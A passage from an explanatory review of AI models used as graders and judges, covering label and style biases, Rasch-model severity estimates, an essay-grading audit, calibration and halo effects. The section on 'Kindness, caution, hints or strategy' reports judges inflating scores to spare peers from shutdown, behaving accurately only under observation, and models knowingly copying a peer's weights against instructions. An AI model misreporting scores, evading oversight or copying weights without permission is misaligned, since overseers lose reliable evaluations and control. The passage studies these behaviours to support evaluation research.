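None of the differences is statistically significant, and for two of the panels the difference is smaller than the gap between identical conditions. Only the GPT panel shows any sign of a real effect.

When Dietrich removed the names from only the second-round messages and kept the fact-checker's name, the averages changed by at most 0.018. Dietrich attributes this to two opposing effects cancelling out. But removing the names from one place measures only the effect of names in that place, which was close to zero here, so there were no opposing effects to cancel. The judges moved towards their peers whether or not they saw names. Some of this movement may not be deference, since a judge whose first score was unusually high or low by chance would tend to score closer to the others on a second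 attempt.

Labels can matter more when a judge has few other cues. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences and then rate the selections on a 7-point scale. The models wrote nothing themselves, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections once the analysis accounted for the quality of each selection, the severity of each judge and two judges that barely used the scale. But they rated a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of which model had made it.

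Statements of authorship had a similarly small effect in the coding experiments on self-attribution bias. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised scores for novelty but lowered scores for feasibility.

Even a filename can affect a judge's rating. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three judges rate four human-written texts, each under six filenames, 152 times per combination. Most of the average effects were below 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the largest was 0.28, but some effects on individual texts were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. A developer who looked only at the average would find a slight bias against Claude's own name and might ignore it, although the filename could change the result for a particular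 author.

Labels that name people and institutions can also affect ratings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with over 1,000 economics papers, in which language models rated the same papers higher under the names of top male authors and elite institutions than when they were anonymous.

### Why removing names is not enough

Hiding names removes the effect of a label, but a judge may still favour a model because of how it writes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight judges ranked eight answers to each medical question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. The preference therefore did not come from seeing names, which may even have led judges to hold back a little.

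Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, found that style can reveal which model wrote a text in TRUST, even though the model writes in an assigned role. Dietrich had originally assumed that the role would shape the text more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to say which of four model families had written an analysis of a political statement. It was right 70% of the time without examples, compared with 25% for guessing, and almost always right after seeing 40 labelled examples. A much smaller model trained for the task did nearly as well on new statements. One stylistic clue is GPT-5.2's stock phrase, "not verifiable as stated".

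This shows that the texts contain the information, but not that judges use it. Without examples, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance, so not every judge can recognise its peers. All the texts also came from the same prompt, and the families might be harder to tell apart across three different roles.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied whether recognising their own answers affects judges' verdicts. Five judges compared their own answers to reading-comprehension questions with those of other models. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to prefer it if it recognised the answer as its own. Replacing two words in that answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference. The same change had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the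 result.

To remove the difference in style completely, Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer in its own words. Its preference for its own answer grew stronger. The judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. Rewriting can't fix this, because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will prefer it whoever wrote it. Anonymising is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes the label effects, but it can't make a judge independent of a model that shares its mistakes.

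### Kindness, caution, hints or strategy

One possible explanation for the leniency towards models at risk is that training on human approval may have taught models to be kind to whoever they assess. This would explain why they protected human colleagues as well as AI peers, and cooperative colleagues more than uncooperative ones. It doesn't explain why the judges in the stakes experiment became harsher on MT-Bench refusals. The researchers who repeated the peer experiments also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. Its total protective behaviour hardly changed between the stage before preference training and the finished model, so preference training doesn't seem to have created the tendency in that model.

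A related explanation is that safety training makes models cautious about causing harm, and they count a shutdown or a dismissal as harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated reasons for refusing support this directly, but the stakes experiment does not. If the judges had wanted to spare the model they were rating, permanent shutdown should have affected them more than retraining, but the average shift in the complete results was 1.3 points for shutdown and 2.2 for retraining. A judge worried about harm to people should also have become stricter when millions of people were about to use the model.

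A judge may also treat the prompt as a hint about which verdict its author expects, and there is good evidence that judges are suggestible in this way. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges inspected records of agents' work that contained a planted cue. Cues that asserted a particular fault affected the verdicts far more than cues that asked the judge to check for that fault. On four of the five datasets, cues suggesting failure overturned more correct verdicts than cues suggesting success, so judges are not inherently lenient.

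Hints in the prompts could explain much of the peer experiment. The trust score has no bearing on whether 20 answers are correct, so a model might reasonably infer that someone included it to influence the judgment, as it would in a story about loyalty. Hints explain the stakes experiment less well, because the shutdown prompt described a "critical safety audit", which if anything suggests that the judge should be strict.

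The last possibility is strategy, in which the judge knows the honest score but misreports it to get the outcome it wants. Gemini 3 Pro's notes about passing the threshold fit this description, as does scoring accurately only under observation. In the replication, the reasoning of two Kimi models also showed that they usually knew they were breaking their instructions when they copied a peer's weights. But a model playing a part in a story might write the same notes. The stakes experiment gives no evidence of strategy, because the shifts were small and inconsistent.

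One explanation probably won't cover every model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models similar shutdown decisions and found that some overrode the instruction, some refused on principle and some complied. The small shifts in the stakes experiment and the deliberate inflation in the peer experiment may also have different causes. Experimenters could test possible causes separately, for example by giving the judge the working history without the threat of shutdown, or the threat without the history.

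A developer can reduce the risk without settling the cause. A judge that scores answers rarely needs the pass mark or the consequences of falling below it, so it can return a score for a separate program to compare with the pass mark. This is harder with an agent that reads company files, because it may find the consequences there, as the judges at OpenBrain did. A second judge could then score the same work without access to the files, and a person could review any work on which the two scores differ.

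## Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

When two judges give the same work different scores, one may be harsher. Their averages show this if both scored the same set of work. If they scored different sets, a low average could come from a harsh judge or from weak work. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that can often separate these two causes. It splits each rating into the quality of the work, the severity of the rater, the difficulty of the criterion and the steps of the scale. Examiners have used it on human raters since Linacre set it out in 1989.

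### From pass or fail to a full scale

The model extends an older one for test questions with right and wrong answers. In that model, as Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. For a judge that passes or fails work, quality (θ) takes the place of ability and severity (α) takes the place of difficulty:

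$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \alpha)}}$$

Quality and severity are both measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. For work of quality 1 and a judge of severity −0.5, quality minus severity is 1.5 logits, so the odds are about 4.5 to 1 and the work passes with probability 0.82. Under a judge of severity 1.5, the difference is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. The 2-logit gap between these judges always changes the odds by a factor of about 7.4, but its effect on the probability depends on the work. Work of quality 5 passes with probability 0.996 under the first judge and 0.97 under the second, so severity matters most for borderline work.

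On a scale with several marks, the model applies the same idea to each pair of neighbouring marks:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

*P*(*k*) is the probability of mark *k*, and *P*(*k* − 1) is the probability of the mark below it. The criterion's difficulty is δ, so if high marks for grammar are hard to get, grammar has a high δ. The last term, τ*ₖ*, is the step from mark *k* − 1 to mark *k*. Suppose the marks run from 1 to 4, the steps are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the criterion has difficulty 0. The same work of quality 1 then gets these marks:

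| Judge's severity | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5% | 10% | 45% | 45% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 49% | 29% | 4% | 2.2 |

The residual is the rating given minus the model's expected rating. If the first judge gives the work a 2 and the expected rating is 3.3, the residual is 2 − 3.3 = −1.3. A program estimates all the terms together by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed ratings.

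The steps should normally rise, because a top mark should require better work than a middling one. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps followed no consistent order, although the models agreed closely with one another about violence. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the levels of a scale work as intended. The usual repair for disordered steps is to merge some of the levels.

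The formula also assumes that each rater has a single severity for all work and all marks, so it would miss raters who are harsher at some marks than at others. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* examined this pattern and found that it changed who passed and who failed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard version also treats all raters as equally consistent, which may be unrealistic.

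### The zero point and shared work

The formula contains only differences, so adding 3 logits to the quality of every essay and the severity of every rater leaves all the predicted marks unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point. In the Council of Europe chapter on human raters of German essays, Eckes set the average severity of the raters to zero, so a rater with a severity of zero is average for that panel.

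If zero is set at the panel's average severity, it moves when the panel's membership changes. In one panel of two people and ten language models, the harshest rater had a severity of 1.25 logits. Without that rater, the other 11 severities would each rise by about 0.11 logits to bring their average back to zero, even though no rater's scores had changed. Analysts who want a more stable zero can tie it to human scores.

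Raters must also share some work. Suppose Marta and Owen mark one class, two other teachers mark another, and the second class gets lower marks. Either the second pair is harsher or the second class is weaker, and we can't tell which from the marks. If all four teachers marked one essay in common, we could compare the pairs, though only roughly from a single essay.

Eckes's data depended on a small link of this kind. Eighteen trained raters marked 307 essays, usually two raters to an essay. One rater also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those extra marks, the other raters would have fallen into three groups that could not be compared.

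Rater 14 and Rater 10 gave similar average scores, 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale from 2 to 5, but Rater 10 had marked weaker essays. The model therefore estimated that Rater 14 was more severe, at 1.83 logits compared with −1.02 for Rater 10. On the same essays, it estimated, Rater 14 would have averaged 3.15 and Rater 10 would have averaged 3.94. One student's average rose from 4.33 to 4.84 after the model's adjustment, enough to move the student from the second-highest level to the highest.

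### An audit of twelve essay graders

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, Veerendra Sunkavalli applied these methods to 12 language model graders and 2,377 student essays. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 200 on each of five criteria, up to 1,000 in total. Their human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and each essay has only one set of scores, with no record of who gave it. The 1,400 English essays came from four tasks in ASAP, a public collection, and each had scores from two trained raters.

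The graders were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model. None came from OpenAI or Google, and all of them predate the strongest models of late 2026. Each grader scored each essay at least three times, using a setting that let its output vary between attempts. It had to return only scores, within 100 tokens, so it could not reason at length first. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the English part.

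Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analyses before collecting data, and amended them once before calculating any of the planned statistics. The record of this is in Sunkavalli's own files, so no outside source confirms its date. But the audit prominently reports the planned tests that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely.

On the Portuguese essays, the graders' average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The other ten graders also averaged below the human scores. Spread over the five criteria, the gap between the two extremes is 44 points per criterion, more than one 40-point step on the scoring scale. The graders' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose its grader by correlation would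 have had no warning of the difference in severity.

On the English tasks, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe grader was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters' averages differed by about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 graders will usually be farther apart than those of two. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and that of the graders' severities was still 8 to 15 times the human pair's.

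The order of the graders was less stable than the size of the gap between the extremes. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 11 graders, that means about 3 of 55 pairs changed places. In English, tau was only 0.56, or about 12 of 55 pairs. This may be partly because the English graders were close together. On the first English task, nine of the 11 were within 7 percentage points, so small shifts could reorder them. The gap between the extremes on that task was 33% of the scale with the old wording and 26% with the new.

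The graders' severity also changed from one collection to the other. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient grader in Portuguese, scored 19% of the scale below the human raters in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from the harshest grader to the middle of the panel. The two collections differ in language, rubric and type of essay. Changing the rubric alone can have a large effect. In a separate test on Portuguese essays, replacing the five criteria with a single overall score moved some graders' severity by more than three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

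The differences in severity didn't clearly affect which grader ranked best. Sunkavalli ranked the graders by quadratic weighted kappa before and after correcting for severity, and no change in the ranking was larger than chance could produce, but the test could detect only fairly large changes. On this evidence, severity is mainly a problem when somebody uses the marks themselves, for example to decide who passes.

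### What calibration repairs

The simplest correction uses an anchor set, a fixed set of work with trusted human scores. The developer has the grader mark the set, calculates its average difference from the human scores, and subtracts that difference from all later marks. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the grader's error is a constant difference. The root mean square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives large misses extra weight, splits into two parts:

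$$\text{error}^2 = \text{average difference}^2 + \text{remaining error}^2$$

The first three columns of figures below are from the audit, and the last follows from the formula.

| Grader | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Error | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
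| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

After a simple correction, the harshest of the 12 graders has the smallest remaining error, and the only lenient one has the largest. A school that picked the grader closest to human marks on average before correction would have rejected the harshest one.

But the remaining errors are large for every grader. The audit's figures imply that the human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than this, even with its average difference from the human scores removed. Some of the error comes from the human scores, since another human marker would also have disagreed with them, but the Portuguese collection has no second set of scores to show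 how much.

Sunkavalli tested calibration on essays outside the anchor set. The graders' average error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced the error to 154, although this gain could be due to chance. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178, probably because 100 essays are too few for it.

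The effect on passing and failing was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, and calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%. Wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%. A grader that misplaces one essay in four still should not decide alone who passes. Nova Lite was also the harshest of the cheap graders, so most of the others would gain less from calibration. Sunkavalli added all these calibration tests after the planned study.

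On the first English task, where a second human rater's marks served as the standard, the uncalibrated graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. The first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

### Why other studies found smaller differences

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) seems to contradict the audit. The study compared ten language models, from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1, with two certified human raters of an American examination in Chinese. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails, and every rater gave each of the 120 texts an overall mark from 0 to 6. Gemini 2.0 was very harsh, with a severity of 1.25 logits, but the other nine models were between −0.37 and 0.50. The two human raters were at −0.20 and −0.81, so the gap between them was about 70% of the range that those nine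 models covered.

To make the studies easier to compare, the next table gives the standard deviation of the raters' average marks as a share of the scale, calculated from the published averages. For the German essays, those averages are already adjusted for the quality of the essays each rater marked.

| Essays | Human raters | Language model graders |
|---|---|---|
| English, *LLM Judges as Raters* | under 1% (2 raters) | 4% to 8% (11 graders) |
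| Portuguese, *LLM Judges as Raters* | no figure | 6% (12 graders) |
| Chinese, Jiao and colleagues | 5% (2 raters) | 5% (10 graders) |
| German, Council of Europe | 13% (18 raters) | none |

The language models differ in severity by about the same amount in every study, but the spread among human raters ranges from under 1% to 13%. Most of the apparent contradiction between the studies therefore comes from the human raters. The 13% is for the German raters, who were trained specialists whose marking was monitored. Their scale had only four levels, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but it is hard to maintain that trained raters generally agree to within 1%.

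The 1% may be misleading. If the scores labelled "rater 1" and "rater 2" in the English collection each come from many people, differences in harshness would average out within each label. The two labels could then have nearly the same average even if individual raters differed a lot.

Instructions could also explain some of the difference. In the Chinese study, one of the certified raters guided each model with scored examples, while the audit's graders had only a written rubric. The examples may bring models closer to a common standard, as training is meant to do for people, but neither study tested this. The Chinese study is also small, and its journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against using it to rank models.

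*Judging the Judges*, a paper presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on English essays. The model was relatively lenient about the development of ideas and harsher about language conventions. Opposite tendencies on different criteria can cancel out, so two raters with the same overall severity may still mark differently. A student with good ideas and poor spelling would get a different score depending on who marked the essay. A match between one model and one expert is also consistent with the audit, in which some graders were much closer to the human scores than others.

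When models and people differ, the models are usually stricter. All 11 model graders gave lower marks than the human raters on all four English tasks. In the Chinese study, both human raters were more lenient than all ten models when marking separate criteria. Sachdeva and Boudol found something similar for hate speech, though the term "severity" is confusing there because a high rating means a more hateful comment. A rater with low severity gives high ratings easily and so flags more comments. All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, so they were stricter with the people who wrote the comments.

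In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones flagged less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity), which brought them closer to the human median. Newer models might therefore differ less from people on this task. The audit gives no reason to expect the same for essays, since its harshest grader in Portuguese was one of the newer Claude models.

### Scores that crowd towards the middle

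Central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, appears in the Rasch model as widely spaced steps. In the example with four marks, the lenient judge gave the top mark 45% of the time. If the steps move from −1.5, 0 and 1.5 to −3, 0 and 3, the same judge gives the top mark only 15% of the time and a 3 in 69% of cases. An analyst can therefore measure central tendency by estimating separate steps for each rater and comparing their spacing. The standard form uses the same steps for all raters, so an analyst using it can detect the habit only indirectly.

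The indirect method uses infit, a statistic that compares the size of the residuals with what the Rasch model predicts. Its expected value is 1, and a value well below 1 means that the ratings vary less than predicted. Jiao and colleagues treated values below 0.7 as a possible sign of central tendency. For overall marks, infit was 0.58 and 0.60 for the two human raters and 0.70 or above for the language models. The researchers concluded that the human raters showed a minor central tendency and the language models showed no clear one.

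That conclusion is weakly supported because a low infit has several possible causes. Eckes lists central tendency, halo, and raters consulting each other. A careful rater whose marks stay close to the best estimate of quality could also have a low infit. Data on how often each rater used each mark would be more direct evidence.

A related pattern is compression, in which a grader is too generous to weak work and too harsh on strong work. On the Portuguese essays, the audit's graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this apparent compression is a statistical artifact called regression to the mean.

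The illusion arises because the human scores contain luck. An essay among the top fifth is there partly because it is good and partly because, on average, its marker was generous. Another marker would usually score it lower. If *m* is the average score and *r* is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality, then the expected true quality of an essay with human score *x* is

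$$m + r(x - m)$$

Suppose *m* is 600 and *r* is 0.6. Essays with a human score of 900 then have an average true quality of 780, and essays with a score of 300 have an average of 420. A perfect grader would appear 120 points too harsh on the first group and 120 points too generous to the second.

To remove the illusion, Sunkavalli used two independent human scores, sorting the English essays by the first rater's score and comparing the graders with the second rater. The second rater's random errors played no part in the sorting, so they should even out within each group. On two of the four tasks, all 11 graders still became harsher relative to the second rater as quality rose. A third task showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, which had long stories, the typical grader became more lenient relative to the second rater as quality rose.

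Compression therefore occurs in some tasks, though the Portuguese figures probably overstate it. Subtracting a constant won't correct compressed marks, because weak essays need a different adjustment from strong ones. To check for compression, a developer needs at least two human scores per essay, which many anchor sets lack.

### When the human scores need correcting

The human scores used as the standard in calibration also contain rater effects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a many-facet Rasch model to marks that 15 trained raters gave to machine-written news summaries for OpenAI. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe. One of the severe raters also had widely spread steps, which suggests a strong central tendency.

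Correcting for these habits changed which summarising system looked best. T5 had the highest raw average among the models. Its score fell between those of two baselines, the human-written reference summaries and the first three sentences of each article. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of them had apparently lost points because severe raters had scored many of its summaries.

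The corrected ranking assumes that separately fitted models have the same zero point, which is a weakness of this result. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a model to each system's summaries, each with its own zero, because a joint model that included the systems could not be estimated. If different raters marked different systems, a zero based on the raters' average severity could shift from one system to the next. They describe the paper as a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raters' severity affects human labels than that the corrected ranking is right.

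Correcting for severity also can't make people agree about what is good. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the ratings that eight people gave to 1,600 summaries and another to the ratings of 17 small open-weight language models. With severity removed on both sides, the two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37. The correlation was 0.41 with only the seven largest language models, and 0.69 when the researchers also dropped the five crowdworkers and kept the three experts. The choice of human raters made much more difference than the choice of models. If the wrong people mark an anchor set, a grader adjusted to match it will move towards the wrong standard, even if an analyst has carefully removed those people's severity.

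### Using the method on language model graders

Having every human rater mark every essay is usually too expensive, so the Rasch model is needed to compare their severity. A language model grader can mark every essay, several times if necessary. The audit did this for about $460, and on its complete data Sunkavalli found the same order of graders with the Rasch model as with averages. A developer with a complete set of marks can therefore measure severity by subtracting averages. The Rasch model is more useful when the data have gaps, such as when several people have each marked part of the anchor set.

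A severity estimate applies to a grader together with its prompt, its rubric and the kind of work it marks. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions about hate speech, four of the nine models became significantly more reluctant to give a higher rating, with the odds changing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. If such a small change can alter severity, an instruction to act as a "harsh evaluator" should alter it too. Marking harshly under that instruction isn't role abandonment, but a correction calculated under a neutral prompt would no longer fit. A new version of the model also needs a new estimate.

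The anchor set should come from the same population as the work to be judged in actual use, and be marked with the same rubric and prompt. The audit suggests that 30 to 100 essays are enough to estimate a constant difference. Halo needs other remedies, because subtracting a constant from each criterion does not change how strongly the criteria correlate.

To test whether a judge favours particular work, the analyst can add a term for each combination of judge and author. This term shows whether the judge is more lenient towards, say, its own answers than its general severity predicts. Sachdeva and Boudol added similar terms for each combination of judge and the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted.

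Such a term can measure favouritism only if the quality estimates come from another source, such as human scores or software tests. It also measures only a constant difference, so a judge that gave all its own answers the same high mark would look merely lenient.

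## Halo between rating criteria

Shifting every mark by a constant corrects for a severe grader, but not for one that gives a student the same mark for argument, structure and grammar. The total may still be fair, but a student with good ideas and poor grammar can't tell from the marks what to work on. A high correlation between criteria doesn't prove that the grader has this fault. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so even a perfect grader's marks would correlate.

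Psychologists call the correlation between criteria that exists in the work itself true halo, and the part that the rater adds illusory halo. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe how raters add it. Some form a general impression that affects every mark, some are swayed by one striking feature such as legible handwriting, and others don't understand how the criteria differ. A language model could do any of these. If it gives all its marks in one reply, it also has the earlier marks in its context when it writes each later one.

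### Three measures on five essays

Suppose Marta and Owen mark five new essays out of 10 for argument and grammar. A large panel of other teachers has also marked the essays, and the last column shows the mark we would expect each essay to get, given the panel's view of its overall quality. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that Marta and Owen are equally severe and the two criteria are equally difficult, so each essay has the same expected mark for both teachers and both criteria.

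| Essay | Marta, argument | Marta, grammar | Owen, argument | Owen, grammar | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| H | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| I | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| J | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The weakest measure is the correlation between criteria, averaged over all pairs. It is 0.71 for Marta and 0.94 for Owen, but we can't say how much of either figure is halo, because both teachers' marks rise with the quality of the essays.

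The spread between a rater's marks for the same piece of work is a slightly more direct measure of halo. Marta's two marks for an essay differ by 0.8 points on average, and Owen's by 0.4. A small spread suggests halo, but a rater who avoids the ends of the scale will also have a small spread.

The third measure removes overall quality first. Subtracting the expected marks from Marta's gives residuals of 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1 for argument and 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 for grammar. Owen's residuals for argument are the same as Marta's, and for grammar they are 1, 0, −1, 1 and −1. Each set adds up to zero and has squares that add up to 4, so the correlations are

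$$r_{\text{Marta}} = \frac{1 - 1 + 0 - 1 + 1}{4} = 0 \qquad r_{\text{Owen}} = \frac{1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1}{4} = 0.75$$

When Owen is unusually generous about an essay's argument, he is usually generous about its grammar too, whereas Marta's generosity about argument doesn't predict her grammar mark. Even this measure isn't conclusive, because it removes only the effect of overall quality. Vocabulary and grammar may both depend on how much a student reads, for example, in which case their residuals would correlate even for a perfect rater.

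Analysts have also looked for halo in infit, the statistic that compares the size of the residuals with the Rasch model's prediction. Eckes and Jin explain that this often fails because halo can push infit in either direction. If the criteria are about equally difficult, a rater with halo gives marks that are too predictable, and infit falls below 1. If the criteria differ a lot in difficulty, the model predicts uneven marks, the rater's similar marks fit badly, and infit rises above 1.

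### Halo in human raters

Eckes and Jin applied a version of the many-facet Rasch model that Jin and Chiu had designed to find halo. It sorts raters into two classes:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \alpha - (1 - x)(\delta + \tau_k) - x\,\tau^*_k$$

As before, θ is quality, α is severity, δ is the criterion's difficulty and τ*ₖ* is the step up to mark *k*. The new term *x* is 0 for a normal rater, which gives the ordinary model. It is 1 for a halo rater, who applies a single set of steps (τ*) to every criterion, as if all the criteria were equally hard. A program estimates the probability that each rater is a halo rater.

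The 18 raters of German essays from the previous section used three criteria, and none of them clearly belonged to the halo group. One had a 0.74 probability of belonging, but with a standard error of 0.44. In a second set of 206 essays, 12 raters used nine criteria, and three of them had probabilities of 0.95 or more. The new model still fitted the data no better than the ordinary one, and using it changed students' ranks in the second set by less than one place on average. Halo seems to have been mild among these trained raters, although it would have been hard to detect because most of them marked only 20 to 50 essays and the criteria were similar in difficulty.

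The model also misses some halo. If a rater always gave grammar one point less than argument, the grammar mark would add no information, but the rater would still count as normal because the marks would preserve the difference in difficulty. A language model could easily score this way.

The order of the criteria may also influence the halo effect. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020), 11 newly trained Korean raters marked 30 English essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back. Each rater marked the essays three times, once with the criteria in the standard order, once in reverse order and once in random order.

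| Order of criteria | Average correlation | Average variance within an essay | Separation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.66 | 4.68 |
| Reverse | 0.79 | 0.56 | 4.36 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.59 | 6.44 |

The separation index shows how clearly the raters distinguished the criteria by difficulty. The random order produced the least halo according to that index and the correlation, but the standard order produced the least according to the variance within an essay. Kim suggests that the standard and reverse orders both put similar criteria, such as content and organisation, next to each other, so that an impression carries over from one to the next. The order had only a small effect on the correlation, and two of the raters showed halo in every order.

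The difference was larger between these raters and four experienced teachers, who marked the same essays on one criterion per session, with sessions at least a week apart. The teachers' correlations between criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 and averaged 0.39. Experience probably explains some of this difference, but the long gaps may too, because they made it hard to remember the other marks.

Halo does little harm when the marks are used only to rank students overall. Kim cites research in which halo was only weakly related to accuracy, and halo can even make a ranking more reliable.

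### The audit's two comparisons

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of 12 essay graders, Sunkavalli planned to test whether language models show more halo than trained people, measuring halo as the average correlation between residuals. The Portuguese essays had no identifiable human raters, so the human figures came from two English tasks (7 and 8 in their collection) for which pairs of trained raters had scored separate traits.

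The graders averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The human values were 0.00 to 0.07 on task 7 and 0.26 on task 8, or about 0.15 overall. The graders had to exceed the human average by more than 0.10, and they cleared that margin by only 0.016. The comparison also mixed two languages and two kinds of rubric, so the difference may not have come from the raters.

Sunkavalli then had the 11 graders still available score the same traits of the same English essays as the humans, and fitted one model per task to everyone's scores, which reversed the result.

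| Task | Language model graders | Median grader | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No grader showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either task. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the result of the planned analysis, and considers the question unresolved.

The human figures also changed, from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although the humans' marks stayed the same. The audit attributes this to calibration, the set of ratings to which the analyst fits the model. Marta and Owen's marks show how this can happen. Owen's correlation of 0.75 depended on expected marks from a large panel. If only Marta and Owen had marked the essays, the expected mark for each essay would be the average of their four marks, which gives 3, 3.75, 4.75, 6.5 and 7. Owen's residuals would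 then be 0, −0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0 for argument and 0, 0.25, −0.75, 0.5 and 0 for grammar, with a correlation of −0.14. Owen's general impression would make up half of the standard we compare him with, so most of it would disappear from the residuals.

The two humans on each English task were probably in the same position when Sunkavalli fitted a model to their scores alone. In the joint model, 11 of the 13 raters were language models, so the expected scores mostly reflected how the language models scored each essay. If both humans noticed a merit that the language models' scores did not reflect, they would have raised all their marks for that essay, which would look like halo. The human-only calibration may therefore have hidden human halo, and the joint calibration may have exaggerated it.

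Two other results fit this explanation. On the Portuguese essays, the human scores had a residual correlation of 0.48, higher than that of 11 of the 12 graders. The six Claude models, which made up half the panel, all fell between 0.15 and 0.22. These models may be better at separating the criteria, but graders that resemble one another also pull the expected scores towards their own, which lowers their apparent halo.

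Residual correlations from different studies can be compared only if the studies used similar tasks and panels. Within a single study, giving humans and language models equal weight in the quality estimates would make the comparison between them fairer.

### One call for each criterion

The obvious remedy is to ask for each criterion in a separate call, so that the model can't see its other marks. This is easy with a language model, whereas with people it requires several raters per essay or long gaps between sessions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the cost rises much more slowly than the number of calls.

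Sunkavalli tried grading each criterion in a separate call, using the six cheapest graders on 125 Portuguese essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six graders improved. But a lower correlation doesn't prove that the marks became more accurate. Each call may add its own random error, and noise that doubled the variance of every residual would also cut 0.31 to about 0.16. A better test is whether the marks for each criterion move closer to human marks for that criterion.

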